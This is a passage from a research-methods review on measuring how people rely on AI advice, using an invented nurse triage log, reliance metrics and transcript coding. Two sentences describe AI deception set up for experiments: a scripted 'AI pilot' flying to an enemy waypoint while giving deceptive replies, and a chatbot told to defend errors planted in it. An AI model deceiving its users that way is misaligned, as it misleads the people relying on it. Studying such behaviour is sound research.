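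Asking people only at the end brings a different problem, because they already know the outcome. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports ratings from 21 games that people played with an AI teammate. Trust averaged 3.36 among those who won and 2.44 among those who lost or drew. Only eight games were lost or drawn, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and a better partnership may have caused some of the wins. Still, a nurse who learns that the system misfiled an urgent letter may well remember being more doubtful than she was at the time.

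An interviewer who wants to hear about omissions may have to ask about them directly. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) includes a questionnaire item on whether players ever felt the need to control which targets the aircraft attacked. A "yes" reveals an urge to take over that the player never acted on and that a log would not record. But players answer only after all the games, so their answers can't show when they felt the urge.

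### Letting the AI answer unseen

The nurse's filing system acts before she has judged its answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes trivia tournaments in which researchers separated this kind of delegation from the decision to adopt an answer already shown. Twenty-three experienced players competed in nine teams, with 16 AI agents available as teammates. Over 24 games, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about adoption.

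Each cycle began with a question whose clues gradually got easier. Any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer, but after a wrong answer the whole team was barred from that question and could lose points. Thinking aloud would not have worked because the other team would have heard the players' ideas. Instead, the researchers recorded when teams muted an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

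The team that answered correctly then got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the human players agreed on a first answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. A muted AI still took part in this stage, so a team could stop an AI from acting on its own and still use its knowledge.

The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But compared with the best possible timing, 73 percent of mutings came late, 18 percent came early and only 9 percent were on time. Teams that muted late were relying on the AI by doing nothing, because it kept answering until somebody objected. People objected when a mistake was glaring. When one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence and the right answer was Christ, someone immediately asked to mute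 it. The 73 percent is a harsh measure, though, because a team could have timed its mutings perfectly only if it knew the AI's mistakes in advance.

When the teams could see the answers, their accuracy rose from 43 percent on their first answers to 82 percent on their final ones. When they started with the right answer, they switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7 percent of the time, or in about ten decisions. They failed to adopt an available right answer 3.9 percent of the time, but this rose to 64.5 percent when one of the AIs agreed with their wrong answer.

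The low figure for overreliance also reflects the study's narrow definition, which leaves out decisions where the team had no first answer or wasn't confident in it. These made up about half of all decisions, and the team adopted an AI's answer in 96 percent of them. The adopted answer was right 73 percent of the time, but wrong in nearly 200 cases. Trivia players without an answer have little to lose by trying the AI's, but a nurse who files a letter on the same basis could harm a patient, and the study's definition wouldn't count that as overreliance.

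Because the teams discussed their bonus answers, the researchers could find reasons in the video recordings without asking for them. By one researcher's count, teams that revised an answer cited agreement between AIs in 55 percent of decisions, their own knowledge in 35 percent, an AI's explanation in 4 percent and its confidence score in 2 percent. Yet teams gave up wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation referred to specific clues in the question, so explanations may have influenced players who never mentioned them. The researchers didn't vary the explanations experimentally, however, so the AIs may also have written better explanations for easier questions.

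### What teammates tell each other

Conversation between teammates has an advantage over thinking aloud because teammates talk without being asked to. One trivia player told another to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro", a clear statement about two AIs' reputations that someone playing alone would have had no reason to make. But teammates also influence one another. If one player talks another into checking an AI's answer, the recording shows how the team came to rely on the AI, and either player might have acted differently alone.

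Researchers have also tried to infer trust from the information people choose to share. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, examined 30 teams that operated a simulated drone. Two participants in each team worked as navigator and photographer. They believed that the third member, the pilot, was an AI, but it was an experimenter following a script. Everyone communicated by text. The researchers counted how often someone sent information without being asked, for example when the navigator told the pilot about the next waypoint and its altitude limits.

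The first mission ran normally. In each of the next four, the equipment or the supposed AI pilot failed in a different way. In one, the pilot flew to an enemy waypoint while giving deceptive replies. Unprompted messages generally became more common in the faulty missions. Trust in human teammates tended to rise, but trust in the AI fell, even though the navigator sent it more unprompted information. These messages may have been a form of supervision, since a pilot that has just flown the wrong way needs closer direction. Practice could also explain some of the increase in messages, because the faulty missions always came after the normal one.

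*Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (Bhatti, 2021) used the same data to test whether people trusted a human teammate more when the teammate volunteered more information. The three correlations were −0.02, 0.06 and 0.17, and none was statistically significant. A more elaborate analysis found a link in the faulty missions, but the full statistical model explained only about 11 percent of the variation in trust. Bhatti couldn't run the test for the AI because the scripted pilot never volunteered information.

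Training also affects how much people share. *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* compares three ways of preparing teams that include an AI. Teams trained in coordination shared more information before it was needed, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the AI's failures. Those trained to calibrate their trust reported steadier trust in the AI but performed no better than the control group. The number of unprompted messages is therefore a poor measure of trust in an AI, though the messages can still show who was directing it and when.

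In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with a real AI teammate. They put 179 students into 74 teams. Half the teams had three students, and half had two students and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. Each team had 20 minutes to chat by text and rank 15 salvaged items by how much they would help a stranded crew survive. Everyone, including the AI, had a random nickname, but students often recognised the AI by its flat tone and its messages, which were nearly three times as long as theirs.

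The AI proposed strategies, set priorities and kept asking the others to agree, often repeating itself. Students began to treat it as a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again or put the items in order. They also asked it whether an item was important. Requests like these show someone handing over part of the work, and they are timestamped, so a researcher can find when it happened.

Choi and colleagues concluded that students with an AI teammate did less of their own reasoning and deferred more to the AI. The evidence comes mainly from reading the conversations. On an automated measure of analytical language, these students scored 31.8 and students in all-human teams scored 32.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students didn't submit their own rankings before the chat, so their short replies of agreement could mean that they deferred to the AI or that they already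 agreed with it.

People also choose what to tell a teammate. The students who worked with the AI used more social language than those in all-human teams, and politeness can hide doubt. They didn't need to say that they weren't going to check a claim, and they may have preferred not to in a chat that the AI could read. The nurse's command "show me the last cardiac referral" shows that she wanted to check something, but her silence during the next ten letters shows much less.

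### Choosing a method by the pace of the task

Researchers can use think-aloud when the participant sets the pace of the task and doesn't need her voice for it. They should check in pilot sessions whether she talks. If she makes most decisions silently, the task is probably too fast or too absorbing for this method. If she gives the AI spoken commands, she could press a key to address it and think aloud the rest of the time, but only if the extra key press doesn't slow her down.

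If the task runs continuously but can be paused, researchers should pause it briefly a few times, at moments the participant can't predict. The screen should go blank so that she can't read the answers from it. In the filing study, the researcher could ask which label the system gave the last letter, then whether she would have given the same one. Her answers would show whether she was keeping track of the system's decisions. Asking "Why didn't you stop it?" would make her justify leaving the system alone and suggest that she should have stopped it.

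If researchers can't freeze the task, or if freezing it would disrupt the teamwork, they should let people work normally, record what they say to each other and use cued recall immediately afterwards. The replay should include moments when the person did nothing, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Even a replay can't recover every decision. If Ericsson and Simon are right about how slowly lasting memories form, the nurse may have no memory of a letter she glanced at for two seconds. The researcher should tell her beforehand that "I don't remember" is an acceptable answer.

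## Measuring reliance from logged decisions

Researchers need to compare what the nurse says about her decisions with a measure of what she did. They can calculate several such measures from the same log, and she can appear to rely on the AI much more by one measure than by another.

### Ten letters

In this invented log, the nurse gives each letter an urgency score from 0 to 200, sees the AI's score, and can then revise her own. A score of 120 or more marks the letter as urgent. Every letter has a clear right answer. Letter 1 is about the man with chest pain. The last column shows weight of advice, which measures how far she moved her score towards the AI's.

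| Letter | Right answer | First score | AI's score | Final score | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | 100, routine | 160, urgent | 130, urgent | 0.50 |
| 2 | Urgent | 80, routine | 140, urgent | 95, routine | 0.25 |
| 3 | Urgent | 150, urgent | 90, routine | 150, urgent | 0 |
| 4 | Urgent | 130, urgent | 80, routine | 90, routine | 0.80 |
| 5 | Routine | 60, routine | 40, routine | 50, routine | 0.50 |
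| 6 | Urgent | 140, urgent | 140, urgent | 170, urgent | Undefined |
| 7 | Routine | 50, routine | 54, routine | 62, routine | 3.00 |
| 8 | Urgent | 90, routine | 70, routine | 70, routine | 1.00 |
| 9 | Routine | 130, urgent | 50, routine | 90, routine | 0.50 |
| 10 | Routine | 30, routine | 20, routine | 30, routine | 0 |

The nurse's first answers were right on six letters and her final answers on seven. The AI was also right on seven.

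### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, or agreement rate:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's / all decisions

The nurse's final answer matches the AI's on eight of the ten letters (all but 2 and 3), so her agreement fraction is 0.8. But on five of those eight (5, 6, 7, 8 and 10), she had chosen the same answer before she saw the advice, and would presumably have kept it without an AI.

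The switch fraction leaves those letters out:

switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer / decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's

She initially disagreed with the AI on five letters (1, 2, 3, 4 and 9) and switched on three of them (1, 4 and 9), which gives 3/5, or 0.6. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines both measures this way.

If people never abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed, the two are related by a simple formula:

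agreement fraction = 1 − share of initial disagreement × (1 − switch fraction)

The nurse's rate of agreement with the AI is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Agreement therefore rises when her initial answers match the AI's more often, even if she is no more willing to switch.

This can happen in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make yes-or-no predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. When people predicted incomes with one AI, the agreement fraction was 0.86 but the switch fraction was only 0.54. By the formula, their first answers already matched the AI's advice about 70 percent of the time. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, agreement was higher with five AIs than with one (0.85 against 0.80), but the difference in switching (0.40 against 0.33) could easily be chance. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't count this as greater reliance.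 By the formula, people's first answers seem to have differed from the advice about 30 percent of the time with one AI and 25 percent with the majority of five, which would raise agreement even if people switched equally often.

The switch fraction misses advice that only strengthens a decision. On letter 6 the AI gave the same score as the nurse, and she then raised hers from 140 to 170. She didn't switch, but she may now be less willing to reconsider. Asking for her confidence before and after the advice would help detect this. Tsuchiya and Baba asked their participants this, and confidence rose in most conditions. With one AI, average confidence in predictions about speed dating rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a scale from 0 to 6. The averages cover all decisions, so they don't show how much of the increase came from advice that confirmed people's answers.

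Some experiments can't measure the effect of an AI confirming a person's answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants advice only when it differed from their first answer. Showing matching advice seemed a waste of time because ten students in a preliminary study had never changed an answer that the AI confirmed. But participants learned that advice always meant disagreement, so they could take its absence as confirmation, and the log would not record any effect this had on them.

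### Weight of advice

When people give numbers, researchers can measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

On letter 1 the nurse started at 100, saw the AI's score of 160 and ended at 130. She moved 30 of the 60 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she didn't move, and 1 would mean she adopted the AI's score. On letter 2 she moved a quarter of the way to the AI's score but still called the letter routine, so the weight captures a change that counting switches would miss.

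The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. On letter 6 the nurse changed her score by 30 points, but the formula gives 30/0. A small gap between the advice and the first estimate can also inflate the weight. On letter 7 the AI's score was only 4 points above the nurse's first score and she raised hers by 12, which gives a weight of 3.

How researchers handle such values can change the result. The nurse's average is 0.73 if they leave out only letter 6, 0.51 if they also count any weight above 1 as 1, and 0.44 if they leave out letters 6 and 7.

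*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses two methods. The first drops rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate, then sets any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The second fits a single weight to all rounds, so that rounds with a wider gap between the advice and the first estimate count for more. The second method would give the nurse a weight of 0.41, with no contribution from letter 6 and hardly any from letter 7. The paper also reports results under other cut-offs, which is sensible because the importance of a five-unit gap depends on the scale.

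Setting limits on the weight also hides people who move away from the advice. If the nurse had gone from 100 to 70 after seeing the AI's 160, her weight would be −0.5. Raising it to 0 would make it look as if she had ignored the AI.

An average weight can also hide different habits. Two nurses may both average 0.5, though one moves halfway towards the advice on every letter and the other adopts half the suggested scores outright and ignores the rest. Some advice has no single number to move towards. In the sepsis studies described later, for example, clinicians accepted part of a treatment recommendation.

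### Taking account of who was right

None of these measures shows whether the nurse was right to move. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two that do:

relative AI reliance = decisions initially wrong, AI right, finally right / decisions initially wrong, AI right

relative self-reliance = decisions initially right, AI wrong, finally right / decisions initially right, AI wrong

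The AI could have corrected the nurse on letters 1, 2 and 9, and she accepted the correction on 1 and 9, so her relative AI reliance is 2/3, or 0.67. It could have misled her on letters 3 and 4, and she resisted on letter 3, so her relative self-reliance is 1/2, or 0.5. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the measures decision by decision, which makes them easy to program. For each measure, a decision gets a 1 or a 0 for whether it counts in the denominator and another for whether it counts in the numerator. Dividing the numerator total by the denominator total gives the ratio.

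These ratios can rest on very few decisions, so researchers should report the counts along with them. The nurse's relative self-reliance depends on two letters, and a different choice on either one would have made it 0 or 1. Even if the AI were wrong on eight of thirty letters, and the nurse's first answers were right on six of those eight, the ratio would rest on only six decisions.

Neither ratio includes letter 8, where the nurse and the AI were both wrong from the start. She lowered an urgent patient's score from 90 to 70 to match the AI's, which made her mistake worse.

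Researchers also need to look at the two ratios together, because someone who follows the AI more often will tend to have higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba saw this pattern when people predicted incomes with three AIs. People followed the AIs far more when all three agreed, whether the AIs were right or wrong. Relative AI reliance was 0.90 and relative self-reliance was 0.21 when all three agreed, compared with 0.46 and 0.60 when only two did.

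Rates of overreliance depend on the denominator too. The AI was wrong on letters 3, 4 and 8, and the nurse ended with its wrong answer on 4 and 8, so her rate is 2/3. If researchers count only the letters of those three on which she was right at first, the rate is 1/2. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 1/5.

Published formulas can also contain misprints. The weight of advice formula in the same appendix is inverted, so letter 1 would score 2 instead of 0.5. It's worth testing any formula by hand on one line of the log.

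### What researchers currently report

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments from 2020 to 2025 and found no standard set of measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction, 8 the switch fraction, and only 1 reported weight of advice. These counts don't describe the whole field, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

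The experiments also shared some limitations. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Few tracked how reliance changes as people get to know a system. Most measures work only when there is a right answer, and much of a chatbot's output doesn't have one.

In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, because switching and both relative measures can't be calculated without one. But answering first can change how people use the advice.

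In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Participants saw an AI's verdict from the start, without first giving an answer of their own. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers counted how often people followed or overrode its advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

People who saw only the AI's overall verdict followed it on 67.8 percent of the cars it got right and overrode it on 43.8 percent of those it got wrong. Another group also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details, each with an explanation. They followed correct advice 77.4 percent of the time but overrode wrong advice only 35.4 percent. They were more accurate overall, at 66.9 percent against 61.8, apparently because they followed a mostly reliable AI more often rather than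 because they were better at spotting its mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues assigned people to the displays at random, so they could show that the display affected how often people followed the AI, even without knowing which decisions matched the AI's advice because of that advice.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Participants in that experiment could each have reached about 75 percent accuracy by always following the AI, so on average they seem to have relied on it too little. But they also made mistakes by following it when it was wrong, which researchers usually call overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such contradictions arise because the usual definitions mix two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong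 cases.

They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. For the nurse, this is the same as the switch fraction, 3/5. They then compare her results with several reference scores, calculated here as the share of right answers:

1. The baseline is the better of the nurse's first answers alone (0.6) and the AI's answers alone (0.7), so it is 0.7.
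2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the letter and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. With hindsight, this person would get every letter right except 8, where both answers were wrong, for a score of 0.9.
3. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on letters 1, 2 and 9, or three of the five disagreements. This makes 0.6 the appropriate reliance level. Anyone above it overrelies, and anyone below it underrelies.
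4. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the nurse did. Since the nurse's level is already 0.6, this score is also 0.9.

The difference between the nurse's score and the benchmark then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

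The nurse's reliance loss is 0/0.2, or 0, and her discrimination loss is 0.2/0.2, or 1. She followed the AI the right number of times, but accepted its mistake on letter 4 and rejected its good advice on letter 2. The table compares her with two other nurses who gave the same first answers.

| Nurse | Disagreements in which she followed the AI | Final accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
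|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse in the log | 3 of 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| One who always follows | 5 of 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| One who never follows | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first two are equally accurate but need different help. The nurse in the log needs to recognise when the AI is likely to be right, so telling her to trust it more, or less, would not help. Guo and colleagues measure losses in points scored, so following the AI too often matters little if it loses few points. A hospital could use a scoring rule that penalises a missed urgent letter more than an unnecessary urgent appointment.

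The benchmark of 0.9 is probably too generous. It assumes that the letters contained enough information to tell which answer was right, and they may not have. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the hindsight score as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, work out which answer does better in each group, and test the result on data they held back. Ten letters are far too few for this, and a couple of dozen think-aloud sessions may be too.

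Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and reached some different conclusions from the original researchers. In one experiment, people answered questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations had not improved their results, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

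In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that always following it was nearly the best strategy. The study therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and either saw the AI's prediction at once or made their own first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to answer first may therefore bring how often they follow the AI closer to the ideal rate without helping them recognise bad advice.

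The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't apply to a compromise such as the 130 on letter 1. It also doesn't separate two kinds of misjudgement. The discrimination loss on letter 4 would be the same whether the nurse thought too highly of the AI or too little of her own reading.

### Checking the AI and taking back control

A log can also record what happens between the first and final answers, and afterwards. It might include how long the advice was on screen, whether the nurse opened the patient's record, and whether she interrupted the AI or later reversed its decision. Recording should continue after she accepts the advice, because the programmers studied by Mozannar and colleagues often accepted code and checked it later.

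In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) propose a format for such records. An *enacted delegation trace* describes how control passes between a person and an AI during a task. It has three parts:

trace = (scope, oversight, recovery)

Scope is how much of the task the person hands over and how central that part is. Oversight is the checking the person does after handing it over. Recovery is whether they notice a problem, interrupt or reverse the AI's work, and take back control. If a nurse lets an AI system file eight cardiac letters, opens two of them and corrects one, the eight letters are the scope, opening two is oversight and the correction is recovery.

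Researchers would interpret the three parts together. Someone who hands over a lot but quickly catches mistakes may be supervising better than someone who hands over one small job and never checks it. Chiatti and colleagues would also record time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is, and the apparent stakes. Time pressure matters because a nurse who opens only two of eight letters may be doing her best on a busy afternoon, while the same amount of checking may be careless when she has more time.

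Chiatti and colleagues haven't yet built or tested a system that records these traces. One practical difficulty is that people can recover only from mistakes that occur, so the record has to include the AI's mistakes as well as the person's corrections.

Their evidence so far concerns what people say they would do. Fifty-six students each judged an AI's answers to questions about seven videos, rated their trust in it, and chose how they would use it for a similar task. Across the 392 trials, they chose to use the AI but check its work in 59 percent, to reject its help in 29 percent, and to delegate fully in 12 percent. In the 217 trials where trust was high, they still chose to check its work or reject its help 172 times.

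High trust clearly didn't mean that these students intended to hand over control. But it's easy to say that one would check, and "checking" could mean glancing at the video or working out the whole answer again. A delegation trace could show which of them actually check.

### Signs of overreliance in chat

Conversations with a chatbot often have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people clicked, scrolled, typed and pasted. Seventy-seven people used a chatbot to rank items for survival, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them if users challenged them.

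They measured overreliance by how many planted errors remained in the summary or travel plan, and in the ranking task by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and had a computer group similar ones. Of 154 groups, 54 met their tests for reliability, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. From these they identified five patterns:

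- **Copying.** In the travel task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- **Reading the task.** Those with low overreliance often began by reading the article or the instructions, before turning to the chatbot.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance looked at the chatbot's answer again for each item. Those with low overreliance read it and then ranked the items themselves.
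- **Editing.** When summarising, people with high overreliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance changed particular words and phrases.
- **Hesitating.** In the ranking task, nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time, then typed and revised a question to the chatbot.

The last pattern is a reason not to treat time as a measure of care. These people seem to have had doubts, but they raised them with the chatbot that had made the error. One disagreed with the chatbot, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". A log that recorded only a long pause and a follow-up question could make them look like careful checkers.

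The evidence for the other patterns has limits too. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs without editing will almost inevitably keep the errors in them, so copying is partly another measure of overreliance. Liu and colleagues also gave each short stretch of activity the person's overreliance score for the entire task, so the patterns can show how people who overrelied tended to behave, but not when they were overrelying.

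Liu and colleagues acknowledge other explanations for the same behaviour. People may copy quickly because they are short of time, don't care about the task, or don't know that chatbots make things up. A nurse might also paste an AI summary unedited because she has already checked it against the letter.

Liu and colleagues considered using think-aloud, but in pilot tests unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones seemed to find the task more demanding. Asking people to label their actions afterwards mostly produced descriptions of the actions. The researchers instead collected short accounts of people's strategies after each task, though they admit that these were sometimes vague and rarely explained particular actions. Their description of fast copying as intuitive, low-effort thinking is therefore an interpretation based on a psychological theory, supported only by general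 self-reports.

### What no log shows

Even a very detailed log doesn't show what a person noticed, believed or weighed. The AI gave letter 3 a score of 90, and the nurse kept her score of 150. She may have found a good reason to reject the AI's score, dismissed it because she dislikes the system, or not seen it.

Even the name "weight of advice" can mislead. On letter 1 the nurse moved exactly halfway to the AI's score of 160, and she may have done so by giving it the same weight as her own. But the log would contain the same three scores if she ignored the 160, reread the letter because she saw "urgent", and added 30 points because the man smokes.

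## Coding transcripts and matching them to decisions

The nurse's transcript can help where those three scores can't. After seeing the AI's score for letter 1, she said "Smokes. He smokes, okay," which suggests that she went back to the letter rather than splitting the difference between two numbers. But 25 nurses reading 30 letters each would produce 750 passages like this one. To compare them, researchers have to code the remarks, which means sorting them into categories, and match each passage to its line in the log.

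### One row per decision

Researchers who study reliance usually want one row of data for each decision, so they cut the recording wherever the nurse opens a new letter. They then split each piece where the advice appears and where she gives her final answer. They take these points from the timestamps in the log, so nobody has to judge where one thought ends and another begins.

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, matched speech to actions in much this way. Ten students thought aloud while they used a chemistry tutoring program, and transcription software gave each utterance a start and end time. The researchers attached each utterance to the student's most recent action, such as asking for a hint or typing a value. If a student said nothing between two actions, the earlier action had no utterance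 attached.

This rule works in a reliance study only if the log records the advice appearing as an event. If the log holds only the nurse's clicks, the software will attach "Urgent, it says" to her first answer, which she gave before she had seen any advice. Speech also lags behind thought. A remark that begins within a second or two of the advice appearing may still be about the letter, so it's worth marking such remarks as uncertain.

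Here are three invented rows, using letters from the log in the previous section.

| Letter | First answer, advice, final answer | Speech before the advice | Speech between the advice and the final answer | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine, urgent, urgent | "After meals, so reflux, probably. Routine." | "Urgent, it says. Hm. Smokes. He smokes, okay. Urgent, then." | Mentions advice; names a new fact |
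| 3 | Urgent, routine, urgent | "Losing weight, not eating. Urgent." | None | Silent |
| 4 | Urgent, routine, routine | "Could be cardiac. Urgent." | "Oh. Well, it's probably seen more of these than me." | Mentions advice; defers to the AI |

### Writing the codebook

A codebook gives each code a definition, examples and rules for awkward cases. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, wrote a good one for medical decisions. Fifty family physicians thought aloud about two patients, each of whom might have one of two illnesses, as symptoms and signs appeared one at a time. For each new item, the coder assigned one code for what the physician said about its bearing on the leading diagnosis at that point, and one for the trailing diagnosis. The codes were "supportive", "non-supportive", "unclear" and "nothing". One of them always applied, so the coder couldn't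 skip an item even when the physician said nothing useful about it.

If a physician made conflicting remarks about an item, the coder used the last one. This works for identifying the final evaluation, but a reliance researcher would lose some of the best evidence, such as an objection that a participant raised and then dropped. Separate yes-or-no columns for "questions the advice" and "accepts the advice" would record both responses.

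When participants said a symptom was irrelevant to a diagnosis, Nurek and Kostopoulou coded the remark as "non-supportive". Coding it as "unclear" would also have been reasonable, so they coded the data a second time that way and reached the same findings. Any researcher with a debatable definition can run this check.

People often express doubt indirectly. *What the submission does not show* (2026) examines students' conversations with a language model about mathematics. Students rejected an answer outright in only four prompts. More often, they asked for clarification, which showed that they were judging the answer. Coders who counted only remarks like "that's wrong" would miss the doubt of a nurse who mutters "why urgent?" at the screen.

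Two people can apply the same sensible-looking categories very differently. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), two researchers used an existing set of categories to independently code students' reports of how they had used AI. Their agreement was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They rewrote the definitions, merged some categories and discussed the remaining disagreements until they had resolved them all. This produced a usable dataset, but it doesn't show that the new definitions are clear. To test that, the two coders would have to apply them independently to new reports.

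### Coding blind

Coders should work without knowing whether the AI was right, because a remark like "It's probably seen more of these than me" sounds foolish if the AI was wrong and modest if it was right. They should add the right answers to the table only after they finish coding. Ideally they wouldn't know the nurse's final answer either, since a coder who knows that she switched will look for signs of deference. Nurek and Kostopoulou hid the physicians' ratings from their coders, though some physicians said their ratings aloud. In a triage study, the researcher could remove the last few words of each passage, where the nurse announces her choice.

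It also helps to code the log and the speech separately. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what students were thinking when they "gamed" a tutoring program by guessing rapidly or clicking through hints to get the answer. They identified gaming from the log alone, in clips of eight actions, and coded the speech with a different codebook. In the study of planted chatbot errors described earlier, Liu and colleagues instead based their codebook for people's self-described strategies on the patterns they had found in the log. They wanted to see whether the accounts supported or challenged their reading of those patterns. But coders who already have a category for "copies without checking" will more easily fit a vague account into it than notice that the account describes something else.

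### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders read the same 100 passages and each marks whether the nurse went back to the letter after seeing the advice. Both say yes for 40 passages and both say no for another 40, so they agree on 80 percent. That sounds good, but each coder says yes half the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 percent of passages by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond luck:

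kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these coders it is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is about where researchers conventionally start to call agreement substantial.

The same 80 percent can mean something very different for a rare code, such as whether the nurse voiced doubt about the AI.

| Code | Both yes | Only one coder yes | Both no | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
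|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went back to the letter | 40 | 20 (10 each) | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Voiced doubt about the AI | 2 | 20 (10 each) | 78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Each coder finds doubt in 12 of the 100 passages, but only two passages are on both lists. Chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.79, because two people who usually say no will usually agree. The low kappa is appropriate, since a researcher studying doubt would get a different set of passages from each coder.

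Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, when they compared a language model's coding of 60 interviews with the coding that two experts had agreed on. On one theme, the model matched the experts 93 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. They also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and tends to be higher than kappa when most passages get the same code. AC1 would be 0.75 for the coders who looked for doubt. A reader who saw only that number would think the code worked well, so researchers should report the counts as well as the coefficient.

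Percent agreement between coders is hard to interpret on its own. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, had 20 Swedish family doctors think aloud about whether to prescribe a cholesterol drug. Two coders agreed on whether the doctor was leaning for or against the drug in 92 percent of statements. But in the most common kind of statement, the doctor was reading out information, which doesn't lean either way and is easy for coders to agree on.

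A kappa is also less reliable when it is based on few examples. Zhang and colleagues' two coders both coded 162 of the 401 utterances and reached kappas of 0.77 to 1.00 on four codes. The kappa of 1.00 was for noticing an error, which occurred in 7 percent of all utterances, so it is probably based on about a dozen cases.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their 2023 study of why people override, or fail to override, AI advice. They picked 26 people from 237 volunteers. Half guessed from a short profile whether someone in the US earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and guessed whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

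After five practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 16 cases alone and in silence. They then judged the same 16 in a different order while thinking aloud, with an AI's prediction and an explanation for each. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 16, because the researchers included extra mistakes to see how people handled them. Its normal error rate was about 19 percent for incomes and 25 percent for biographies. In a pilot study, people often didn't notice that the cases were repeated.

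For half the cases, the explanation showed which features had influenced the AI, using bars beside the facts in a profile or coloured highlights on the words of a biography. For the other half, it showed two similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, so people could see whether the AI had got them right.

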